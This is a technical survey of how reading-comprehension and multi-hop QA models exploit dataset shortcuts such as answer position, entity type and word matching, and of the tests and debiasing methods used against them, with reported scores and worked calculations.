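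Chen and Durrett also tested models on WikiHop, the Wikipedia part of QAngaroo, which supplies a list of possible answers. A model that saw the question and the list but no passage chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems with the passage scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. A model doesn't need the passage when, for example, a question asks for someone's employer and only one candidate is an organization. The passage also made little difference when they gave each HotpotQA question ten options. A model scored 68.0% without it, and two models scored 68.8% and 70.0% with it. The wrong options were entities drawn at random from the paragraphs, so many of them were probably of the wrong type.

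### Bad questions or bad models?

One could attribute these results to flaws in the questions rather than in the models. One HotpotQA question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single paragraph names the film, calls it her debut and lists the producers, so using only that paragraph is a valid way to answer. Min and colleagues also draw conclusions mostly about datasets, and urge dataset makers to choose the accompanying paragraphs more carefully. The success of a one-paragraph model, like that of other partial-input models, also doesn't show how a model with the full input finds its answers.

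Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether models rely on shortcuts by adding paragraphs that make the shortcuts ambiguous. In one example, the question is what title the football statistics body IFFHS gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and a model can find it by looking for "IFFHS", "voted" and "1992". To block this shortcut, they copied the answer paragraph and changed the answer to "World's Best Defender". They also replaced its title, and any mention of the other gold paragraph's title, with random titles from elsewhere in the dataset. The copy describes someone else, so it doesn't answer the question, but it fits the shortcut as well as the original does.

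A model might learn to spot these copies because their titles appear nowhere else in the passage. Jiang and Bansal therefore add another paragraph that contains the same title. The new paragraphs replace old distractors. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found no copy that contradicted the correct answer.

The table shows exact match before and after the change, with four copies for each gold paragraph that contains the answer. The two-step model first looks for the bridge entity, such as the name of Schmeichel's father. Two of the models also learned to mark the sentences that support the answer.

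| Model | Ordinary training, original passages | Ordinary training, altered passages | Training with copies, original passages | Training with copies, altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, marks support | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, marks support | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

When the baseline got a question right on the original passage and wrong on the altered one, its answer included text from a false copy 96.3% of the time. Both gold paragraphs were still there, so a model that had followed the chain from son to father to title should have given the same answer. This pattern of errors is what we would expect from a model using the shortcut, though some of the drop in performance may come from the altered passages being harder for any reader. *Ask to Understand* (2022) later found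 that another model, DFGN, also did significantly worse on these passages.

The questions were badly built, and the models trained on them also lacked the skill of multi-hop reasoning. The first problem helps explain the second, because a model can do well on a dataset that seldom requires both steps without learning to perform them. Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut that avoids multi-hop reasoning in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

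Training on altered passages recovered 11 of the nearly 16 points that the baseline had lost, but a higher score after such training is not enough to show that a model now takes both steps. Min and colleagues found a similar recovery in their one-paragraph model, which can't combine paragraphs. When they replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the Wikipedia paragraphs most likely to mislead this model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1. After retraining with distractors chosen in the same way, it rose to 60.1. These distractors were real paragraphs and need not have contained a rival answer, so the two experiments are not equivalent. But the one-paragraph model must have improved by finding other ways to tell the right paragraph from the wrong ones.

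### The disconnected-reasoning test

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, tried to estimate how much of any model's score could come from using the gold paragraphs separately. They call this disconnected reasoning. In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. The year 1947 should lead the reader to India, but India is also the only country in the passage whose independence has a date. For a question with two gold paragraphs, the test works as follows:

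1. Remove the paragraph about the Cold War and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that paragraph, remove the one about India, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and compute its F1.
4. Compare this with the model's F1 on the intact passage and take the lower of the two.

Suppose the model answers "India" with 0.9 confidence in the first run and "Korea" with 0.4 in the second. The test keeps "India", which is correct even though neither run contained both facts. If the model also answers correctly on the intact passage, the question counts fully toward disconnected reasoning. With *n* gold paragraphs, the test tries all 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways of dividing them into two groups and uses the division on which the model does best.

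XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but it could get 54.4 of those points through disconnected reasoning, without combining the facts. The remaining 17.5 points are about the same as for a much simpler recurrent network, so by this measure most of XLNet's improvement over that network was in disconnected reasoning. The test's shortened passages were unfamiliar to the models, which might have distorted the result, so Trivedi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1% or 5% of these passages. This made little difference. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, and as expected, it got nearly its whole score through disconnected reasoning.

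The 54.4 points are better understood as an upper estimate, because XLNet may still have connected some of the facts when both were available, just as Srikanth and Rudinger's inference models used context they didn't need. Trivedi and colleagues also concede that a model that already knows when the Cold War started can connect the two facts properly with one paragraph missing, and the test will count this against it.

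They also proposed a harder task, in which the model must decide whether the passage contains enough information. It gets credit for its answer only if it judges the complete passage and both incomplete ones correctly. When they trained XLNet to rely on disconnected reasoning, it reached 59.8 F1 on the ordinary task and 40.7 on the harder one.

### Asking for the steps separately

Another approach is to leave the passage intact and test a model on each step separately. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used a program to split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions, then corrected the results by hand. One original question asks in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A model correctly answered "1999", but when asked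 which film had Schwarzenegger in that role, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

Three leading models failed at least one sub-question in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they had answered correctly. Exact-match scoring exaggerates this failure rate because it rejects answers such as "City of Angels" when the expected answer also includes the word "film". Under a looser standard, the paper's counts give a rate between 38% and 49%. Some of these failures may also have a harmless cause, since the models had trained on long questions and the sub-questions were short.

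By the same counts, DFGN answered the first part correctly for 56% of the questions it got right as a whole and 52% of those it got wrong. If it had needed the first answer to reach the second, the gap should have been much larger. The gap was about 3 and 5 points for the other two models, and between 7 and 11 points for all three under the looser standard. *Omanic* (2026) makes this kind of check possible for longer chains, with 967 questions that annotators divided into four steps, each with its own answer.

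### Building questions from single steps

HotpotQA's crowdworkers never saw the distractors, so they couldn't know whether a question would need both paragraphs. For *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) instead started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, and combined only those that passed a test. Their reasoning supposes that a model answers each step correctly with probability *p*, and can answer the last step without the others with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, the model completes all *k* steps with probability at most *p*^*k*, but it can skip to the last and succeed with probability *r*. With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, the full route is better for two steps (0.64) but worse for four (0.41). Longer questions therefore make the shortcut more attractive unless *r* is very small.

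The question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Before accepting such a pair, the researchers hid Nujoma's name in the second question and gave that question to trained models with the right paragraph and nine similar ones. The researchers usually rejected the pair if the models still found the successor. They also rejected it if models could answer the first question without any paragraph. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed their test.

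Crowdworkers then wrote 24,814 combined questions, each with two to four steps. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors answer other questions in the collection, so a model can't recognize the gold paragraphs by their general character. The researchers also kept single-hop questions, their answers and their paragraphs from appearing in both the training and test sets.

The table compares F1 on three datasets, with models trained on about 20,000 examples from each. 2WikiMultihopQA was built with hand-written rules for combining facts. The last row shows scores for a strong model trained on passages with gold paragraphs removed, as in the disconnected-reasoning test.

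| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Passage without question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question without passage | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Shortcuts score much lower on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultihopQA, partly because MuSiQue is harder in general. With the full passage, the same type of model scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue, so disconnected reasoning reached about 80% of the full score on both.

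When the researchers left out the filter for connected pairs, the one-paragraph score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. When they split the questions at random between training and test sets, it rose to 85.1, and a model that was not shown the question scored 69.5. Material repeated across the two sets would therefore have inflated scores more than questions that let a model skip steps. Some overlap remains, since questions can share a source document even if no paragraph repeats. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, found that only 58.9% of the validation questions share no source document with the training set.

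A second version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a passage that lacks the answer to one step, and models get credit only if they recognize which passage is complete. On this version, the one-paragraph model scored 2.3 and the best model 34.8. But recognizing a missing paragraph doesn't always take reasoning. When Han and colleagues removed the evidence for one step from MuSiQue passages, a classifier that used only word overlap, length and similar features picked the complete passage in 92% of pairs. When they instead kept every paragraph and changed a name so that the steps no longer connected, the classifier fell to 57%, close to guessing. But in a similar test on HotpotQA, a program picked the unedited passage 99.7% of the time by measuring only how probable each paragraph's wording was.

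### Do newer models need every step?

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and removed the evidence for one step. On average across DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, the answer became wrong in only 16.6% of cases on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Removing evidence changed more answers on MuSiQue than on the older datasets, but the models still usually answered its questions correctly.

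Memory could explain much of this, and using it is not necessarily a shortcut. Han and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter model could answer only 3.5% of their MuSiQue questions without a passage, so few answers seem to come from memory alone. Recalling one missing fact is much easier than answering the whole question from memory. A model that knows who Namibia's first president was can read about his successor and still complete both reasoning steps.

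Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that neither memory nor shortcuts would help. They invented new names and added, for each step, a complete false chain leading to a different answer. Removing one step now caused failure in 94.4% of cases, while the models answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly with the full passage. The rise in failures could come from the new names, the false chains, or both. Stronger distractors probably account for a good part of it, since the failure rate was 48.9% on HotpotQA questions to which other researchers had added plausible false chains.

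## Answer position: training on first sentences, testing on the rest

Answer position is easier to study than word matching because a researcher can make a position rule work on every training example by choosing which questions to keep. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) did this with SQuAD in *Look at the First Sentence*, keeping only the 28,263 of its 87,599 training questions whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage. They left the passages whole, so the training data still included the later sentences, but none of the answers were in them.

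BERT trained on these questions scored 37.48 F1 on the development set, compared with 88.63 after training on all of SQuAD. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since BERT scored 85.06 after training on a random sample of the same size.

In the development set, 3,637 questions have their answer in the first sentence and 6,933 have it later. BERT scored 85.81 on the first-sentence answers and 12.12 on the later ones. Weighting the two scores by the number of questions reproduces the overall score:

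(3,637 × 85.81 + 6,933 × 12.12) / 10,570 = 37.48

BERT therefore answered questions about as well as it did after training on the random sample, but only when the answer was in the first sentence. BiDAF scored 72.91 when the answer was in the first sentence and 4.34 when it was in a later one. It found the exact answer to only 0.66% of the later-sentence questions, or about 46 of 6,933.

XLNet scored 87.24 when the answer was in the first sentence and 16.77 when it was in a later one. These scores imply an overall score of 41.02, not the 45.27 that Ko and colleagues report, so at least one of the three figures must be a misprint or come from a different run. The gap between the first two scores is very large in any case. XLNet did somewhat better than BERT on later sentences, perhaps because it encodes how far apart two words are, whereas BERT encodes each word's place in the input. The models'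 different pre-training could also explain this.

### Cutting and shuffling the passages

Questions answered in the first sentence might differ too much from other questions for a model trained on them to answer the others. To test this, Ko and colleagues kept the same training questions and changed only the passages. In one version they deleted everything after the first sentence, and in another they shuffled the sentences. The table shows F1 on the unaltered development set.

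| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 questions | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| First-sentence answers only | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, passages cut to one sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

Both changes brought BERT more than 90% of the way back to its score with the random sample. BERT could evidently learn from these questions to find answers anywhere in a passage. Its score had dropped because the later sentences were always present in training and never contained the answer. A preference for the first sentence doesn't reduce the training loss when the passage has only one sentence, and it is usually wrong when the sentences are in random order.

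Ko and colleagues don't recommend either change as a remedy. A model could still learn a finer position rule, such as where in a sentence the answer tends to appear. It also can't learn to combine sentences properly if they are missing or out of order.

### What changed inside BERT

BERT starts with one vector for each word, called the word's embedding, and updates it layer by layer with information from the other words. Ko and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a word's vector at a given layer and its embedding, and called this the amount of word information. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

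In the last layer of the BERT trained on first-sentence answers, similarity was high for the first few words of the passage and then fell. It was also higher at the start of the passage than in a BERT trained on all of SQuAD. The correlation between a word's similarity and its score as a possible start of the answer was much stronger in the biased model, especially in the last few layers. The researchers conclude that the biased model's predictions depend heavily on information from the first few words.

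This pattern may be a by-product of the shortcut. Similarity measures only how much a vector has changed, and a word whose vector has changed a lot may have gained useful information from its context. Ko and colleagues also added a loss term that rewards equal similarity across the passage, but BERT's score on later-sentence answers rose only from 12.12 to 15.72. If uneven similarity caused the failure, the score should have risen much more, provided that similarity did become more even.

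Another attempt randomized the position numbers that BERT receives with its words. BERT can take up to 512 words or word pieces, and each position has its own learned vector. For each example, the researchers drew 384 of the 512 numbers at random, sorted them and assigned them to the words in order. The tenth word might be number 12 in one example and number 17 in another. This raised the score to 34.63 when the answer was in a later sentence, but lowered it from 85.81 to 80.73 when the answer was in the first. The numbers still increase through the passage, so low numbers indicate the first sentence.

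### Training alongside a bias model

The remedy that worked best adapts a method from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019). The main model trains in combination with a bias model, which makes predictions from the shortcut alone, and then answers the test questions by itself.

Let $p_i$ be the main model's probability that the answer starts at word *i*, and $b_i$ the bias model's probability. Training computes the loss from a combined probability:

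$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i)$

The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each sum and divides by the total, so the results add up to one. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so $\hat{p}_i$ is $p_i b_i$, rescaled. This is called a product of experts, and the method based on it is called Bias Product. End positions work the same way. This training changes only the main model's parameters.

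Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Write $x^b$ for the part of an example that the shortcut uses, $x^{-b}$ for everything else and *c* for the answer. If $x^b$ and $x^{-b}$ are independent of each other given the answer, then

$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b}) \, \dfrac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$.

Ordinary training makes a model approximate the left side, which includes the shortcut. The aim is to model $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, which excludes it, but one usually can't remove the shortcut feature from the input. The method therefore uses the bias model for $p(c \mid x^b)$ and trains the product of the two models to match the data, so that the main model has to supply the rest. For question answering, Clark and colleagues ignore $p(c)$.

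An invented example shows how this stops the shortcut from reducing the loss. Suppose a passage has 100 words, 20 of them in the first sentence, and every training answer starts in that sentence. The main model initially gives each word a probability of 1%, so the first sentence gets 20% in total. Moving all the probability there reduces the loss by −ln 0.2 = 1.61, even if the model ignores the content of the text. Now add a bias model that gives each word in the first sentence a probability of 5% and every other word zero. The combined probability of the first sentence is already 100%, so the main model can't reduce the loss by favoring that sentence. It can reduce the loss only by finding the right word within it.

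The independence assumption often fails, because other parts of the input may show that the bias model is unreliable for a particular example. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding artificial cues to an inference dataset with three labels. The main model learned to cancel out the bias model's mistakes, and as a result it avoided the label the cue pointed to. It gave that label a probability of 22.5% where a model without bias would give 33%. They therefore proposed Learned-Mixin, which decides for each example how much the bias model should count:

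$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + g(X) \log b_i)$

*X* is the main model's hidden representation of the example, and *g* maps it to a single weight using a small layer trained with the rest of the model. The last step applies softplus(*z*) = log(1 + $e^z$), which is always positive, so the model can't reverse the bias with a negative weight. With *g* = 1, the formula is the same as Bias Product. As *g* approaches 0, the bias model's effect disappears and the main model can learn the shortcut.

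To prevent this, Clark and colleagues sometimes add a penalty to the loss:

$R = \lambda \, H(\mathrm{softmax}(g(X) \log b))$

*H* is entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger *g* makes the bias model's share less even and so reduces the penalty. Ko and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference in their experiments because *g* was already large.

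### Answer positions as the bias model

Ko and colleagues built their bias model just by counting where the training answers were. The sentence-level version gives each word in a passage the share of training answers found in the same-numbered sentence. When all the training answers are in first sentences, this share is 1 for every word in the first sentence and 0 for all other words. The word-level version uses word positions instead, so the tenth word of every passage gets the share of training answers that start at the tenth word.

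The table shows BERT's F1 after training on first-sentence answers with each remedy.

| Remedy | Answer in first sentence | Answer later | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Random place numbers | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Even word information | 86.17 | 15.72 | 39.96 |
| Word-level, Bias Product | 87.08 | 12.88 | 38.41 |
| Word-level, Learned-Mixin | 86.56 | 13.43 | 38.59 |
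| Sentence-level, Bias Product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Sentence-level, Learned-Mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

With the sentence-level counts, Learned-Mixin reached 79.79 on later sentences, while Bias Product reached 18.73. The gap is strange, since both had the same information about where the answers were. Ko and colleagues report that the learned weight averaged 7.42 and take this as a sign that the two models' probabilities need proper balancing.

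A calculation from the paper's equations suggests a more specific reason. The equations use the share of answers where the formula calls for its logarithm. For first-sentence data, this makes log $b_i$ 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, whereas true logarithms would be 0 in the first sentence and minus infinity elsewhere. Bias Product adds 1 to the log-probability of each first-sentence word, which multiplies its probability by *e*, or about 2.7, before rescaling. Learned-Mixin first multiplies the 1 by its weight. At the average weight of 7.42, the factor is $e^{7.42}$, or about 1,670.

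In the invented passage of 100 words, a factor of 2.7 raises the first sentence's share of the probability from 20% to 40%. The main model can still reduce its loss by 0.90 by learning the position rule, more than half of the original 1.61. A factor of 1,670 raises the share to 99.8%, so learning the rule can reduce the loss by only 0.002. This is probably why Learned-Mixin worked and Bias Product did not, although we can't tell from an average weight what happened on each example.

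Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They show that with a plain product, the ideal main model gives each answer a probability proportional to its true probability divided by the bias model's probability. If the bias model understates how skewed the data are, the main model has to learn the remaining skew. A factor of 2.7 severely understates the skew when every answer lies in the first sentence. Their result doesn't cover Learned-Mixin, whose weight changes during training. But Clark and colleagues also saw large weights, averaging 5.16, with another bias model that gave all the words in a sentence the same score. They suggest that a model can often scale up such a weak bias model.

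The explanation also fits the results with shortened passages. With a factor of 1,670, practically all the probability during training is divided among words in the first sentence, as when the passage has just one sentence. With Learned-Mixin, BERT scored 81.64 overall and BiDAF 62.84, very close to their 81.18 and 63.21 with shortened passages. XLNet's results fit less well. It scored 79.16 with Learned-Mixin and 82.84 with shortened passages, and Bias Product more than doubled its score on later sentences, from 16.77 to 39.93, so the size of the factor can't explain everything.

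The word-level counts probably failed for a similar reason. If answer starts were spread evenly across 25 positions, each position would have a share of 0.04. That share would multiply a word's probability by only 1.04, or by 1.35 with a weight of 7.42.

Learned-Mixin is not clearly better than shuffling the sentences, which needs no bias model. Shuffling gave slightly higher overall scores for BERT and BiDAF and a much higher one for XLNet, 86.18 against 79.16. Learned-Mixin also lowered scores on first-sentence answers by about six points for BiDAF and five for XLNet. Shuffling may prevent a model from learning to combine sentences, but this matters little on SQuAD, where most questions need only one. It would matter more on a dataset such as MuSiQue.

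### Other sentences, datasets and models

Ko and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on answers from later sentences and again tested on the whole development set.

| Answer sentence in training | Questions | BERT | BERT, Learned-Mixin | BiDAF | BiDAF, Learned-Mixin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 20,593 | 43.14 | 80.36 | 25.74 | 58.36 |
| Third | 15,567 | 52.89 | 77.91 | 19.04 | 53.80 |
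| Fourth | 10,379 | 58.01 | 73.72 | 16.50 | 39.51 |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 66.69 | 72.30 | 19.65 | 27.30 |

BERT did better the later the answer sentence was, although the later groups had fewer training questions. Because sentences vary in length, the fourth sentence can begin at very different places in different passages, so position in the text becomes a less reliable guide to the answer. BERT therefore seems to learn roughly how far into the passage the answer lies, rather than which sentence contains it. BiDAF showed no such improvement, and Ko and colleagues don't explain why.

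On NewsQA, BERT scored 27.99 F1 after training on 17,000 first-sentence answers and 69.94 after training on the full dataset. Learned-Mixin raised the lower score to 44.50. On Natural Questions, BERT scored 56.79 after training on 40,000 first-sentence answers, 72.83 with Learned-Mixin on the same answers, and 78.79 after training on the full dataset. Training only on later-sentence answers gave a still lower score of 49.59. Neither dataset had a random training sample of the same size, so part of each drop may come from having less data. The amount of data doesn't explain the improvements from Learned-Mixin, since the training questions stayed the same.

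Larger models trained this way do no better on later-sentence answers. In *Single-Sentence Reader*, Tran and Kretchmar (2023) trained base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, another relative of BERT, on first-sentence answers. The six models averaged 22.9 F1 on later-sentence answers, compared with 89.8 after training on an ordinary sample of the same size. Both versions of BERT scored 17.5. The large RoBERTa scored 22.2, compared with 34.3 for the base version, and the large SpanBERT also scored lower than its base version.

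As a remedy, Tran and Kretchmar propose a model that reads one sentence at a time. They train it on first sentences alone. At test time, it answers the question separately from each sentence of the passage and returns the answer with the highest confidence. Before the test, another model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "the game" with "Super Bowl 50".

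Reading each sentence separately worked poorly at first, averaging 50.8 on later sentences, because the model had been trained only on sentences that contained an answer and was confident in wrong answers from the others. The researchers then also trained it on questions paired with similarly worded sentences from other passages, which didn't contain the answer, and the average rose to 73.4. Forcing the model to always give an answer raised it to 76.8. But for the base version of BERT, the scores on the two groups then come to about 75 F1 overall, whereas Ko and colleagues got 81 by shortening only the training passages and testing on whole ones. The experiments differ in some details, but reading each sentence separately seems to hurt more than it helps here.

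### No gap after ordinary training

All these models were trained on deliberately skewed data. When trained on all of SQuAD, BERT scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on later ones. Only about a third of SQuAD's training answers are in the first sentence, so always looking there would fail on most training questions. The development-set scores alone give no sign that an ordinary SQuAD model follows this rule. With almost no gap to correct, Learned-Mixin changed the scores only slightly, to 88.38 and 88.47.

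The experiment therefore shows what models learn when a position rule always works, but it doesn't show that SQuAD models normally learn that rule. Ko and colleagues defend the extreme setup by arguing that nobody can guarantee answers will appear in the same places in real use. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) includes answer position among seven features that SQuAD models might exploit, but reports the effects of remedies only for the other six.

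Position can also mislead models on other tasks. *Technical Report* (2023) examines this in models that label names and parts of speech, and *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) groups SQuAD questions by where the answer starts to test whether search models favor passages with early answers. Ko and colleagues expected less position bias in models that write out an answer instead of marking its position, but left testing this to future work. *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* (2024) later studied such models because earlier remedies had dealt only with extractive tasks.

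### Position relative to the question's words

An answer also has a position relative to the words that the passage shares with the question. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, measure the distance *d* from the answer to the nearest shared word. If the answer runs from word *s* to word *e* and a shared word is at *j*, its distance is

- *j* − *s* if the shared word comes before the answer, which gives a negative number
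- 0 if it is part of the answer
- *j* − *e* if it comes after the answer.

The value of *d* is the distance closest to zero. In one example, the question is in what year Notre Dame first granted doctorate degrees. The passage contains "changed in 1924", and the question also contains "in", so *d* is −1. The nearest shared word can have almost no meaning, because the definition includes words such as "in" and "is".

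They trained BERT on four subsets of SQuAD, each with between 21,266 and 33,256 questions, and tested it on every distance. The table shows F1. Bold marks scores for distances that the training subset included.

| Training questions | *d* ≤ −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | *d* ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | **82.2** | **90.8** | **90.3** | **86.5** | **92.5** | **90.1** | **81.4** |
| Shared word before the answer | **78.2** | **88.3** | **88.4** | 67.8 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 69.5 |
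| Shared word right next to the answer | 65.6 | 77.7 | **88.7** | 70.0 | **90.9** | 80.8 | 66.4 |
| Shared word in the answer | 60.8 | 67.9 | 73.1 | **82.9** | 67.7 | 64.7 | 52.9 |
| Shared word after the answer | 68.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 63.2 | **90.3** | **89.4** | **75.4** |

When the nearest shared word had always come before the answer in training, BERT lost about 21 points on questions where that word came right after the answer. At distances the training data included, training on the smaller subsets lowered its score by only 1 to 6 points, so having less data can't explain most of the drop.

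These losses are much smaller than the 74-point gap between BERT's scores on first-sentence and later-sentence answers in Ko and colleagues' experiment. They are also harder to interpret, because choosing questions by *d* may change the kinds of questions and answers in the training set, and there was no control like shuffling, which removes the position cue but keeps the questions the same.

Shinoda and colleagues tried two bias models. One is a fixed rule that favors words on the appropriate side of a shared word, so using it requires knowing how the training set is skewed. The other is a BERT model whose only input is a row of ones and zeros marking which passage words also occur in the question. It can learn which distances are common, so nobody has to specify them. With this second bias model, Learned-Mixin raised the score at *d* = 1 from 71.6 to 82.7 for the question-answering BERT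 trained with shared words before the answer, but lowered its scores by one or two points on the distances in its training set.

The fixed rule did worse on most unseen distances, but the comparison may be unfair because the formula printed in the paper favors the wrong side. When shared words come before the answers, it gives high probability to words before a shared word. If the experiments used this formula, Bias Product would have taught the main model to avoid answers before a shared word. This would explain why its score at *d* = 1 fell from 71.6 to 25.2, and why its score at *d* = −1 fell from 74.1 to 29.1 in the mirror-image case, where it was trained with shared words after the answer.

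Unlike absolute position, relative position makes a difference even after ordinary training. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored above 90 when the nearest word shared with the question was one or two words from the answer, and about 82 when it was farther away. Small distances are also the most common in SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Mikula and colleagues likewise found that BERT did worse when no question word was within about seven words of the answer. When they compared human annotators with one another, only the length of the answer made a considerable difference, which gives some reason to doubt that distant answers are simply harder.

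Learned-Mixin didn't close this gap. When Shinoda and colleagues applied it to the full training set with the bias model whose input is only ones and zeros, BERT scored 82.5 for *d* ≤ −3 and 81.2 for *d* ≥ 3, almost the same as before. F1 rose from 67.1 to 80.4 on questions that share no words with the passage, but there were only 15 such questions, and the researchers call the result unreliable.

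## How shortcut questions displace comprehension during training

In the position experiments, the shortcut worked on every training question, but ordinary datasets also contain questions on which it fails. Lai and colleagues studied how this mixture affects what a model learns. They suspected that models rely on shortcuts because too many training questions allow them, and tested this with pairs of questions that differ mainly in whether a shortcut works.

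### Two versions of each question

They built two datasets from SQuAD. In both, the intended skill is recognizing a paraphrase. The first, QWM-Para, tests it against type matching, and they made it as follows:

1. Keep a question only if it begins with "who", "when" or "where" and its answer sentence contains no other entity of the right type.
2. Translate the question by machine into German, then into Chinese, then back into English. "Who was rated as the most powerful female musician?" becomes "Who was named the most influential music girl?"
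3. Discard the question if more than 25% of its words, leaving out common function words, occur in the answer sentence.
4. For the challenging version, keep the whole passage. For the shortcut version, delete the other sentences that contain an entity of the right type.

In the example passage, *Forbes* rates Beyoncé the most powerful female musician, and a later sentence mentions another singer, Lisa. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so the word "who" is enough to find the answer. In the challenging version, the model has to match the question to the passage's differently worded statement about Beyoncé.

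SpM-Para tests the same skill against word matching. The researchers started with questions that share at least 75% of their words with the answer sentence, and translated the answer sentence instead of the question. They kept the translation if it still contained the answer and no more than 25% of the question's words. The challenging version contains only the translated sentence, while the shortcut version contains both the original and the translation. They shuffled the sentences in every passage so the two answer sentences would not always be next to each other.

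QWM-Para has 6,306 pairs for training and 766 for testing, and SpM-Para has 7,562 and 952. Lai and colleagues checked 20 training pairs from each, 80 questions in all, and found 76 answerable. By their counts, the four unanswerable questions were all challenging versions with faulty paraphrases. Of the 40 challenging versions, 30 were answerable and required recognizing a paraphrase, the skill they were meant to test. The shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut versions.

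### Changing the share of shortcut questions

The researchers trained BiDAF and BERT on each dataset with ten mixtures, ranging from 0% to 90% shortcut questions, and averaged five runs of each. On the challenging test questions of QWM-Para, BiDAF's score fell from 69 F1 with no shortcut questions in training to 55 with 90%. Its score on the shortcut versions changed much less. BERT's score on the challenging questions also fell, as did both models' scores on the challenging questions in SpM-Para.

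One test question asks when Luther graduated. The passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. BiDAF answered correctly after training only on challenging questions. When shortcut questions made up more than 70% of the training set, the model still matched "when" to a date but no longer matched "graduate" to receiving a degree.

Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of shortcut questions makes it harder for models to learn to recognize paraphrases. But if the training set stays the same size, raising that share also removes challenging questions. In QWM-Para, going from 0% to 90% shortcut questions cuts the number of challenging ones from 6,306 to about 630. BiDAF might have scored just as badly after training on the remaining challenging questions alone, and the researchers report no such test. Their result shows that shortcut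 questions are a poor substitute for challenging ones, but it doesn't show that adding shortcut questions does harm.

The score of 69 also has more than one possible explanation. Lai and colleagues first take it as evidence that even a simple model can learn to recognize paraphrases. In an appendix, however, they note that BiDAF and BERT did much better on the shortcut versions even without training on any of them. They suspect that the models were guessing among the entities of the right type. If a question asks for a person, such a guess is right half the time when the passage names two people and always right when it names one.

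To prevent this guessing, a variant of QWM-Para replaces the entities in the challenging passages with random people, times and places. Beyoncé might become "America", so looking for a person no longer helps. The shortcut versions use random replacements of the same type, such as "Bella". After training on challenging questions alone, both models did about equally well on the two versions, which supports the guessing explanation. The gap again widened as the share of shortcut questions rose. This widening is harder to interpret, because the challenging passages penalize a model for expecting the answer to a "who" question to be a person, which is correct in English.

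### Are shortcut questions easier to learn?

Lai and colleagues then trained BERT on one kind of question at a time and measured how quickly it fit the training questions. They used only 1,000 pairs because BERT fit nearly all of the full datasets within one or two passes. On QWM-Para, with six questions per step, BERT reached 90 F1 after 250 steps on the shortcut versions (about one and a half passes through the data) and 350 steps on the challenging ones (just over two passes).

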